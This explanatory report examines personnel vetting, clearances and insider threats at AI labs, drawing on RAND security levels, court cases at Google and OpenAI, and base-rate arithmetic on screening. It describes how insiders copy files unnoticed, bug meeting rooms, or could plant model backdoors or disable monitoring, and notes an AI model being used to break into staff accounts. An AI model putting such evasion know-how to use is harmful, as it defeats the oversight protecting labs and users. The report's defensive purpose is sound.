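# Personnel vetting, security clearances and security hiring as limits on how fast AI labs can protect themselves from insiders

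## What is personnel vetting, and why might it slow an AI lab's security?

Personnel vetting is the checks an organisation uses to decide whether to trust someone with access to something valuable or dangerous. The checks begin at hiring and, in stricter systems, continue for as long as the person has access. Governments vet the officials and contractors who handle state secrets, and nuclear plants and banks vet many of their staff. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have a newer version of the same problem. They most need to protect information, and their own researchers and engineers have to work with it every day.

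Security specialists use "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information who could misuse it, knowingly or not. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, and it covers practically every employee as well as contractors with door passes. Vetters try to find the few insiders who would do harm, and those few become threats in different ways.

One is the planted applicant. A foreign intelligence service trains someone, helps them become a strong candidate, and waits for the lab to make an offer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls this "candidate placement" and describes it as costly but highly effective. A service that does this at scale can draw on agents it trained long before it took an interest in the lab.

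Another kind of insider joins honestly and is later recruited by an outsider who offers money or romance, or makes threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a recruiter can create the grounds for a threat. He asks for a small favour that seems harmless, then tells the employee that it was a serious and perhaps criminal breach, and that he will report it unless the favours continue. No check at hiring could have caught this employee, because the recruitment had not yet begun.

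In the third kind, nobody recruits the employee, who acts out of a desire for money, a better position elsewhere, or revenge. For instance, in an indictment the US Department of Justice released in 2025, prosecutors accused a former employee of a large American technology firm of uploading its proprietary technical information and leaving to start a company.

These categories overlap in practice, because recruiters look for disgruntled employees. Some leaks are also accidental. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, most of them from security work, who ranked attacks through people as the highest priority. Much of their concern was about researchers saying too much in casual conversation or at conferences. Training may help prevent such leaks, but vetting mostly won't.

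### What an insider could take or damage

The obvious target for theft is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs hardware to run the model and a description of its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights. He can then use the model without any of the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

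Thieves who steal a training method get no working model, but the method may improve every model they train afterwards, if they have the computing power and engineers to use it. Training methods are also much harder to guard than weights. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so a lab can watch for anyone moving a file that large, but a training trick may fit into a few sentences that a departing employee remembers. Source code is somewhere between the two, since it can contain an entire training system and many people have copies on their machines.

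An insider might also tamper with a system without stealing anything. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft, and gives the example of a foreign power planting backdoors in an AI system to exploit in wartime. Such backdoors would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so it has little commercial reason to pay for prevention. An insider with the right permissions could also switch off the safeguards that limit what a model will do, or the monitoring that would reveal a theft.

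Vetting matters most for weight-access roles, whose holders could copy or alter model weights or disable their protections. Experts disagree about how many of these roles a lab needs. Some of those RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the lab cuts the number of people with authorised access to perhaps the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. The number matters because vetting two thousand people would create a backlog that vetting thirty would not.

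### RAND's five security levels

People discussing AI security usually measure a lab against five levels that RAND defined in 2024. Each level describes the kind of attacker the lab's defences should stop, and RAND classifies attackers by how many people and how much time and money they have.

- Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs: one person with some expertise, several days and up to $1,000. Multifactor login, sensible passwords and basic staff training go most of the way.
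- SL2 stops most professional hackers who are trying their luck: one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000. The lab keeps its weights on servers only, never on laptops, and brings in outside reviewers. Its threat model leaves insiders out, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates (about ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million) and insiders, who have far less money but start with real access. The lab reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, hardens the software through which they do so, and sets up an insider threat programme.
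- SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups: about a hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million. The top states can run more than a hundred such operations a year. The lab now tests the integrity of its employees from time to time and bans unauthorised devices.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion behind each. Outside production use, weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, under protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this, and that a lab would probably need help from national security agencies to do it.

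Insiders first appear as a threat at SL3. RAND grouped them with crime syndicates because the two cost about the same to defend against, though the defences only partly overlap. The typical insider at that level acts alone. But each level includes the threats below it, and states also recruit and plant people, so a lab aiming for SL4 or SL5 has to plan for an employee backed by an intelligence service.

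Personnel requirements rise with the security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who apply the same five levels to training methods, want commercial or government services to screen new hires in sensitive posts from SL3 upward. At SL4 they add requirements to report relationships and limits on foreign travel. At SL5 they want staff with government clearances "or an equivalent verification process", though they concede that even cleared personnel are an imperfect defence against a planted agent. A company can therefore buy the vetting it needs at SL3, but by SL5 it depends on a government to clear its staff unless someone builds an equivalent process.

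### The vetting chain

A vetting case depends on several people and can wait on each of them. The vetter first confirms that the applicant is the person in the documents. The vetter then checks criminal and court records, and sometimes credit history, and asks universities and former employers to confirm the applicant's claims. For many private-sector jobs, the process ends about here. For more sensitive posts, an investigator also interviews the applicant and people who know the applicant, asks about such things as debts and foreign contacts, and follows up on any inconsistencies.

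Adjudication is a separate step that follows the investigation, in which an adjudicator decides what the investigator's findings mean for access. A brother in Shanghai or an old bankruptcy doesn't settle the decision by itself, and weighing it takes more time and a kind of judgement that the record search didn't require. The length of the investigation alone therefore understates the wait, so the useful figure for a lab is the total time from the start of the case to the decision.

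A favourable decision makes a person eligible for access, but the organisation still grants access only to the systems the job requires. The person then undergoes continuous vetting, in which ongoing automated checks of records replace a fresh investigation every few years. The security office can then learn of an arrest or a sudden debt in time to act. This step is the most relevant to employees who become a threat after joining, though it will miss a bribe that leaves no public record.

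Governments and employers both run versions of this chain, but government investigators can consult files that private firms cannot see. A security clearance is a government's finding that a person is eligible for classified information at a given level, such as Secret or Top Secret. People cannot apply for one on their own. A company must sponsor them, and it can do so only for classified work and only after the government has approved the company itself. An AI lab's weights are ordinarily commercial property, not classified information, so an engineer who could copy them may not legally need a clearance and may have no way to get one.

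Employer vetting depends on the applicant's consent and on what employment and privacy law permits. The lab, or a screening firm it hires, checks records open to private parties, and the lab decides whom to hire and what they can access. Governments could help without taking over the process. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists wider access to government vetting programmes among the measures that labs and officials might arrange voluntarily.

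### Foreign-born, foreign national, foreign person

Many arguments about vetting AI researchers concern people from abroad, and three similar terms for them have different legal consequences. "Foreign-born" means born abroad, whatever the person's citizenship now. A "foreign national" is someone who is not a citizen. "Foreign person" is a narrower term from US export law for a non-citizen who is not a permanent resident or a refugee or asylee whom the law protects.

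The terms "foreign-born", "foreign national" and "foreign person" can apply differently to three researchers at a San Francisco lab who were all born in Beijing. One who has become a US citizen is only foreign-born. One with a green card (permanent residence) is also a foreign national, but not a foreign person. One on a temporary work visa is all three. Normally, only the citizen can hold a US clearance. The green card holder can't, but may work with export-controlled technology that the lab might need a licence to show the visa holder.

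The terms "U.S. person" and "foreign national" are easy to confuse because they overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' rules for SL5 give "cleared U.S. persons" as an example of who may have access, and in the same sentence rule out routine sharing with foreign-national staff. A green-card holder is both a US person under export law and a foreign national, so whether they may have access depends on the word "cleared".

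### Three pipelines, and what money does for them

A lab that wants protection from its own staff may have to wait for government clearances (where a post requires one), private vetting, and the hiring of security specialists to design and run the protection. In each case, the lab makes a request and some time later has a person it can trust or who knows how to do the job.

Extra money shortens these waits less than it shortens waits for equipment. A lab can order more cameras or login keys, pay for fast delivery, and switch suppliers if the first is slow. But only the government can grant clearances, so the pace depends on how many trained investigators and adjudicators it has, and a lab can't pay to move its staff up the queue. Money speeds up private vetting more, because a screening firm can put more people on a case. The firm still has to wait for a court clerk, a university abroad,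 or an applicant reconstructing ten years of addresses, and it may be unable to get some foreign records at any price.

Security specialists are hard to hire because their skills take years of work to acquire and few employers offer the practice. RAND calls for qualified security staff on call at all times from SL2. At SL3 it calls for a team with concrete experience of advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced attackers, often states, who may stay hidden in a network for years. SL4 requires more of that experience, plus the ability to discover software flaws that nobody has reported. A lab can benefit by outbidding another for a specialist, but if all the labs bid at once, pay rises while the number of specialists stays roughly the same for a while. Some specialists must also be vetted before they can start this work, because anyone who could switch off the protection holds a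 weight-access role.

Equipment and facilities can also be slow to put in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list physical infrastructure and supply-chain checks, alongside personnel programmes, as things a lab can't set up quickly, and they warn that the isolated facilities of SL5 can take years to complete. A slow clearance therefore delays a lab's security only if everything else, including construction, is finished first.

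*The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets out the aims of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together lab decision-makers, security researchers and government representatives. The project wants American labs to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. If vetting and hiring took longer than that, the plan would fail unless the lab had started them well before the decision or needed to vet or hire very few people. It is still unclear which of clearances, private vetting and specialist hiring holds a lab back, and by how many months.

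## What have insiders at AI companies done?

Slow vetting endangers a lab only if vetting would catch the people who do harm, so the few known cases matter as much as the waiting times. A jury has ruled on one insider who took AI secrets, the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. Prosecutors have charged an engineer at OpenAI, who denies the charge, and companies have accused other former employees in civil lawsuits. Anthropic has told investors about job applicants who used false identities.

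### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies and joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing from Google three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

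The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence against Ding. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a machine for training models, but the summary lists no model weights. Ding pitched investors on an AI supercomputer of his own, adapted from Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

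By then he had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and had founded another. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either connection, although he had visited the first company in China in late 2022 and had begun joining investor meetings.

The jury convicted Ding in January 2026, nearly two years after his arrest, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had that intent or knowledge during the months he was copying files, and threw out those seven counts but left the theft convictions in place. In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison. MLex's *Former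 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing. Some later news reports mention the January verdict but not the August ruling, so readers could easily think he is still convicted of spying for China.

An investigator who looked for ties to the Chinese state when Google hired Ding might have found nothing. He applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, months after the copying had ended. Export law would also have been little help, because Ding was no longer a foreign person when he started copying files. He probably was one when he joined Google, but he got his green card in 2021.

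Google could have asked him every year about outside jobs and foreign travel. He might have lied, but the company could have checked some of his answers, and catching a lie would have given it a reason to look further. Google could also have watched for bulk copying. He uploaded files for about a year, and whatever monitoring Google had didn't stop him. The Justice Department's announcement leaves out how Google found out.

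### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had a strong and fairly ordinary Silicon Valley CV. The National (2026) lists a degree from MIT, internships at Meta, Microsoft and SAP, and a master's from Berkeley. He became a permanent resident of the United States in 2020, and OpenAI hired him in July 2025.

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). People often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it or join meetings there. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*,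 citing the Financial Times, attributes the discovery to a routine check.

OpenAI said its own investigation identified Alfozan and that it then went to the FBI. In the same statement, the company said it had found no sign that anyone had improperly accessed or extracted model weights, source code or customer data (Yeni Şafak, *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*). Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

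Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, a point his lawyer at the time, William Pernik, stressed to The National. Pernik said nobody had shown the defence evidence of either offence, the allegations seemed "wholly out of character", and a person's birthplace "is not evidence of anything". Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

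Prosecutors have since said, in a filing on 23 November, that they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September, as The Straits Times reported in *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They also described a photograph on his phone of a confidential document about a partnership with another company. In an earlier filing, which AFP covered in *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried several times to recruit him for an AI venture in the kingdom. They said he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both.

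The defence says that Alfozan has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and portrays him as an over-curious tinkerer. In mid-November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A few days later one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse still granted bail, saying that he had no "spy story" in front of him, as The Times of Israel reported in *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. By 3 December prosecutors were seeking to return him to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence wants a later date.

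When OpenAI hired Alfozan, it could have known his nationality and at least some of his connections in Saudi Arabia. His lawyers later said he had made 20 trips there in five years, as Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. A government adjudicator would have weighed all this, but many immigrants with family abroad have similar histories. The recordings that prosecutors describe date from September 2026, about 14 months after he joined.

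It's also hard to see how a stricter judgment of him would have protected the conference room, since OpenAI had already decided to keep him out of those meetings. If the allegations are true, he got into the room anyway. OpenAI believes the device had been there for only two days when staff found it. But prosecutors say he was recording throughout September, so OpenAI may have missed several weeks of recording.

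### Files taken to a rival, and applicants with false names

Employees who change jobs can take secrets with them without any foreign state being involved. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential files when he left for OpenAI. It sued OpenAI a month later. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026, let xAI try again, and dismissed it for good in June. She found that xAI had failed to show enough of a connection between OpenAI and the alleged theft, as Engadget reported in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. The dismissal doesn't establish whether Li took anything.

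Apple and OpenAI accuse each other of stealing trade secrets. Apple alleges that people who left it for OpenAI helped steal at least 481 trade secrets, mostly about hardware and design (Mekelburg, *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*). OpenAI denies this. It accuses a man who worked at OpenAI for six months of sending himself dozens of documents about prototypes and then going back to Apple (WAM, *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers*, 2026). These claims concern devices more than AI models, and the case is still open.

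A background check can do little about any of this, because it can't predict which competitor will make an applicant an offer in two years. A company has a better chance if it reviews what departing employees copied in their last weeks and asks new hires to confirm that they have brought nothing from their old employer.

Hiring checks can catch applicants with false identities. Before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Constantin (2026) quotes the passage in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. In it, Anthropic gave no numbers and did not say who the applicants were or whether any of them got a job. Companies tend to list every risk they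 can think of in such filings, but Anthropic described this one as something that had already happened. It also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

### What OpenAI's staff could read

The damage an insider can do depends on what the employer lets staff see. In November 2026, a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV drew partly on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single large repository, called a monorepo. Anyone with access could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. In the past, the company also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the messaging service Slack, and some employees worried that a determined thief could find important information there.

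OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, the model weights or other critical details of its models. Both OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI's account is compatible with that of the sources, who were partly describing earlier years. If OpenAI is right about the weights, an engineer browsing the monorepo could not have copied a model from it, but might still have learned a lot about how the company builds one. Reuters does not report how many people had access.

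The monorepo's complexity used to give it some protection, because a thief would have struggled to find anything in it. Reuters points out that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now sift through that much material. The Alfozan case may include a small example of this, with documents instead of code. Prosecutors say he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to look for information about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Without the tool, he would have needed some idea of where to look. But the tool also left a record that a security team could have monitored, since his alleged queries are now in court filings.

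Broad access also helps outsiders. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the monorepo.

All this affects how many people a lab has to vet, because every engineer who can read the sensitive work holds a sensitive post.

### Did hiring fail, or access and monitoring?

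| Case and status | What the employer could know at hiring | When the conduct began | How it came to light | Check that could have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google: convicted of theft, appealing | Chinese nationality; no reported warning sign | May 2022, three years after he joined | Not explained in the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict | Alerts on bulk copying; regular questions about outside jobs and travel |
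| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI: charged, pleaded not guilty | Saudi nationality and connections; US permanent residence | Allegedly by September 2026, about 14 months after he joined | Staff found a device; OpenAI's investigation led to him | Control of who enters meeting rooms; more frequent searches for devices |
| Xuechen Li, xAI: civil claim | No reported warning sign | Allegedly before August 2025, when xAI sued him | Not explained in reports of the rulings | Review of copied files when someone leaves |
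| False identities, Anthropic: company statement | The false identity, if the check is good enough | At application | Anthropic disclosed it to investors | Identity checks before an offer |

The Ding case and, if the allegations are true, the Alfozan case suggest that access control and monitoring after hiring were weak. Both men had been in the job for more than a year when the conduct began, and no publicly reported warning sign would clearly have justified rejecting either of them. Restricting the most sensitive work to staff with a US clearance would have excluded both, because neither was a US citizen, but it would also have excluded every honest colleague without citizenship. The restriction might also soon have stopped excluding Alfozan, who had a naturalisation interview booked for 6 November.

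Four cases are too few to show how often insiders turn or how well screening would identify them. They also over-represent people who passed the hiring checks and were later caught. When a company turns away a spy at the hiring stage, there is no trial and usually no news story. The table would also miss an agent who has worked at a lab undetected for years. Leaving out the spies who were turned away makes hiring checks look less useful than they may be.

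Outside opinion doesn't fill the gap. After Alfozan's arrest, security consultant Randy Watt told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint republished, that one discovery means "half a dozen" more. He may be right, but the article gives no data to support that number. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells insider-risk software, told the paper that employers traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust them, and so miss threats that develop later. He has a commercial interest in that view, but Ding's case fits his description.

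A lab can therefore do a lot against insiders like these without waiting for government security clearances. It can lock meeting rooms, restrict who can read what, and flag bulk copying. It needs people to design those controls and act on the alerts, so the shortage of security specialists may delay this work more than the wait for clearances.

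## How much insider risk does vetting remove?

Vetting reduces insider risk only as far as it can tell disloyal staff from loyal ones, which is hard when almost everyone is loyal. Suppose an AI lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom would steal or sabotage its models, and uses a screen that flags 80% of disloyal employees and wrongly flags 10% of loyal ones. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody knows the real ones. The screen would flag four of the five disloyal employees and about 500 loyal ones. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be disloyal, and one disloyal employee would pass.

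When a condition is rare, even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. If each name took one investigator a week, checking this list would occupy ten investigators for about a year. Meanwhile, the lab would have to either keep some 500 loyal people away from sensitive work or let four disloyal people continue doing it.

Changing the assumptions changes the result a lot. The fractions below are averages over many imaginary labs.

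| Assumed group and screen | Disloyal people flagged | Loyal people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 staff, 5 disloyal; catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 4 | about 500 | 1 in 126 |
| 5,000 staff, 5 disloyal; catches 100%, wrongly flags 10% | 5 | about 500 | 1 in 101 |
| 5,000 staff, 5 disloyal; catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 4 | about 50 | 1 in 13 |
| 200 staff, 0.2 disloyal; catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 0.16 | about 20 | 1 in 126 |
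| 200 staff, 2 disloyal; catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 1.6 | about 20 | 1 in 13 |
| 200 staff, 2 disloyal; catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.6 | about 2 | 1 in 2 |

Cutting false alarms improves the odds that a flagged person is disloyal by about ninefold, while catching every disloyal employee barely improves them. Screening 200 people instead of 5,000 always saves work, but it improves the odds only if disloyal people are more common among the 200. That's plausible for weight-access roles, because a foreign service would try to place or recruit someone there, but less plausible for employees who act out of a grudge. In the rows with two disloyal people among the 200, the other three go unscreened, so the lab needs access controls to keep them away from the weights.

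### What the polygraph study found

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. US law bars most private employers from using it, but the same arithmetic applies to any screening method. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumes the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

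If an examiner sets a sensitive threshold to catch most of the spies, eight of the ten fail the test, along with 1,598 loyal employees. A more forgiving threshold reduces the false alarms to 39, but only two spies fail and the other eight keep their access. The forgiving threshold still classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of the test when spies are this rare.

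The assumed accuracy was also generous. The council drew its estimates from 57 studies that all tested people about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. It concluded that polygraphs can distinguish lies from truth about such incidents "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening is harder because the examiner asks general questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, and an honest person may be unsure of the answer. Only one field study, which was flawed, directly tested accuracy in screening job applicants. Spies may also train to beat the test.

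The council did think polygraph screening could deter some people and prompt others to confess, because they believe the test works. But it worried that officials would also believe the test works and relax other safeguards. It advised any agency using the test to treat a failed result only as a reason to investigate further.

A routine polygraph helped expose Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia. According to *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), he began selling them in June 1994 and did not pass the polygraph in October 1995. The result prompted surveillance and an inquiry into his travel and finances, and the authorities arrested him in November 1996.

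The US Department of Energy, whose nuclear laboratories the council had discussed, later reduced the number of employees covered by its polygraph testing from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the sensitive setting in the council's example, that would reduce false alarms from about 3,200 to at most 400.

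### Americans who spied after the government cleared them

Katherine Herbig's study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre covers 209 American citizens who were convicted of espionage or related crimes, or against whom there was clear evidence. By her figures, 138 held a security clearance when they began, 62 did not, and the status of nine is unknown. More than half of the 62 still relied on a clearance, either an accomplice's or one they had once held.

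This doesn't mean that clearances fail, because people who sell state secrets mostly have jobs that give them access to secrets. Millions of Americans held clearances over those seven decades, so the known spies are a tiny fraction of them. Vetting may be part of the reason, but perhaps very few people want to spy anyway.

The government had vetted the 138 before their spying began, which suggests that many changed after they were hired. *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) likewise says that organisations sometimes hire people who are hiding an intention to spy, but that more often a person's circumstances change later. About half of those who began spying from 1990 onward were 40 or older when they started, so a check at the start of their careers would have come many years too early.

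Some, though, had agreed to spy before they reached their most sensitive posts. Ana Montes's training with Cuban intelligence in 1985 included practice polygraphs, and she went on to become the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. She spied for Cuba for 17 years. Cuban intelligence also recruited Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He found one at the State Department and later received a Top Secret clearance.

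How much insider risk a hiring check can remove depends heavily on how many insiders, like Montes and Myers, already intend harm when they are hired. Suppose one in five future insiders does, and the check catches 80% of those. It then removes 16% of future insiders. If half intend harm from the start, it removes 40%. These inputs are again assumptions, and the results are shares of people rather than of damage. The difference matters because a planted agent with a state's support may do far more damage than an angry engineer.

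Motives also limit what an investigator can find. Among those who began spying in 1990 or later, Herbig judged the main or only motive to be money for 37%, loyalty to another country or cause for 35%, disgruntlement for 15% and a wish to please someone for 10%. Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209, and all five began before 1980.

Most spies also volunteered. Of the 207 whose route into espionage is known, 120 offered their services, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and family or friends recruited the rest. *The Insider Espionage Threat*, an older Defense Department text by Heuer, looked only at Americans with clearances arrested over 20 years and found that about 75% had either volunteered or been drawn in by a close American friend who had. An investigator looking for foreign contacts might find none, because a volunteer may not have any until he offers to spy.

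Debt looks like a better clue, since a third of the 209 reportedly had trouble with it in the six months before they began spying. But Herbig's data include no comparison group of honest employees. If we assume that 10% of honest employees also struggle with debt, then in a lab of 5,000 with five disloyal staff, screening for debt would flag about 500 loyal people along with one or two of the disloyal ones.

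Like the AI company cases, her data leave out undetected spies and people whom the checks rejected or deterred. They also leave out foreign nationals such as Linwei Ding. Spies can take decades to become publicly known. Marta Rita Velazquez, who recruited Montes for Cuba, was publicly identified in 2013, thirty years after Cuba recruited her.

That delay makes one hopeful trend harder to interpret. Among people who began spying before 1980, 37% spied for five years or more, against 18% of those who began from 1990 onward. Herbig takes this as good news for counterespionage. It may be, but her data end in 2015, so some recent spies had not had time to reach five years, and others may have spied for longer without anyone noticing.

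### The case for vetting

The list of 504 names overstates the difficulty for checks that verify facts. A vetter can confirm a degree with the university that awarded it, so a careful one will rarely accuse an honest applicant of inventing it. With so few false alarms, a lab can run such checks on everyone. They are also the natural defence against applicants with false identities, and Anthropic has told investors about such applicants.

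Vetting may also keep people from applying. A foreign intelligence service that wants to plant someone has to build a history that will survive investigation, and a stricter investigation makes this harder and more likely to fail. Some services will choose another target. Nobody can count the applicants who stay away, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it could be one of vetting's larger benefits.

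An investigator may also find something an outsider could use to pressure the applicant, such as heavy debts or a hidden relationship. The lab doesn't have to treat this as evidence of disloyalty, and can instead help the employee with the debt or keep them away from the weights until they have dealt with it. Sixteen of the people in Herbig's study seem to have started spying because of an immediate financial crisis, and an employer who knew about it might have been able to help.

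Finally, vetting creates records and duties that a security team can use later. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor with a Top Secret clearance, began an affair with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, so he listed her under a masculine version of her name. The rule didn't stop him, but it led him to make a false statement that investigators could find. Without the rule, he could have kept quiet about her without breaking any promise.

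Vetting reduces risk only if the employer acts on the result. In 1985 Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a firm that transcribed government hearings, had no clearance, having spent several years in drug rehabilitation. The firm left him to destroy classified pages anyway, and he took some home and gave samples to the Soviets.

If one insider could copy a leading model, it may be worthwhile for a lab to investigate 500 loyal people, provided the inquiries are quick and discreet. The National Research Council warned that officials might otherwise have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees. A lab that treated a flag as proof of disloyalty would have the same problem, and many of its researchers could easily find work at a competitor.

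### What continuous vetting adds

Continuous vetting may find what a hiring check could not, and the US government now relies on it heavily. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026, the main federal investigation agency stopped its periodic reinvestigations at the end of June, with a few exceptions. The council, which oversees federal vetting reform, put enrolment in continuous vetting at 78%.

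Continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred enrolled people in the last quarter of 2025, according to a calculation in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board for people with clearances. An alert is new if neither the employee nor anyone else had already reported the issue. At the same rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would get about 56 a quarter, which a small team could probably review. Very few would involve espionage, since a drunk-driving arrest can also set off an alert.

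Resolving the alerts takes people as well as software. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* show that the number of pending cases in which an investigator had to follow up an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the same April-to-June quarter. In *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, Jamison (2026) reports that LaToya Coleman of the contractor ManTech said unresolved alerts had delayed employees' moves into new positions. A lab that copied the system without enough investigators could therefore create a backlog of unresolved alerts.

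It's harder to say how much risk all this removes. The Performance Accountability Council writes that the alerts still provide useful information that was not previously known, but it doesn't report how many people lost access because of them or how many turned out to be spying. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors have also asked what types of alert the system generates and how long they take to resolve. The council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. Official statistics in this area also need some caution, because GAO (2025), Congress's auditor, found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed were unreliable.

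Some warning signs, including divorces and unpaid debts, leave records, but Bishop's affair would not have appeared in a court or credit file. Sudden wealth is also an unreliable sign, because 34 of the 50 spies since 1990 for whom Herbig has payment data received nothing. Colleagues can notice behaviour that databases don't record, but Herbig points out that people are reluctant to report one another.

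A lab can also look for signs of insider risk in its own systems. In a 2006 study that Herbig summarises, Band and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared spies with employees who sabotaged computer systems. They found that many of these insiders had done things on computers that could have alerted their employers, and that many organisations missed or ignored rule-breaking. Ding's uploads from Google's network were a sign of this kind, and no check of public records would have found them.

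## How does a US security clearance work, and who can get one?

The process of getting a US security clearance starts when someone needs access to classified information. Suppose an AI lab agrees to install its model on a classified Defense Department network, and an engineer named Dana has to maintain it. Dana was born in Shanghai, where her parents still live, and became a US citizen some years ago. The government has to approve both Dana and the lab before she can see anything classified, and neither can apply on their own.

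### The lab's own clearance

The lab needs a facility clearance, a government finding that the company may take on classified work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot request one for itself. The agency that wants the work done, or a company that already has a facility clearance, must sponsor the lab. It can do so while the lab is still bidding if the bid itself requires classified access.

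The lab must be organized under US law, operate in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. It also needs a cleared person in each of three roles: its most senior manager, a security officer for the classified work, and an official responsible for insider threats. One person may hold more than one of these roles. A lab with one small classified contract therefore needs a cleared chief executive, even though the engineers who could copy its commercial weights may not need clearances.

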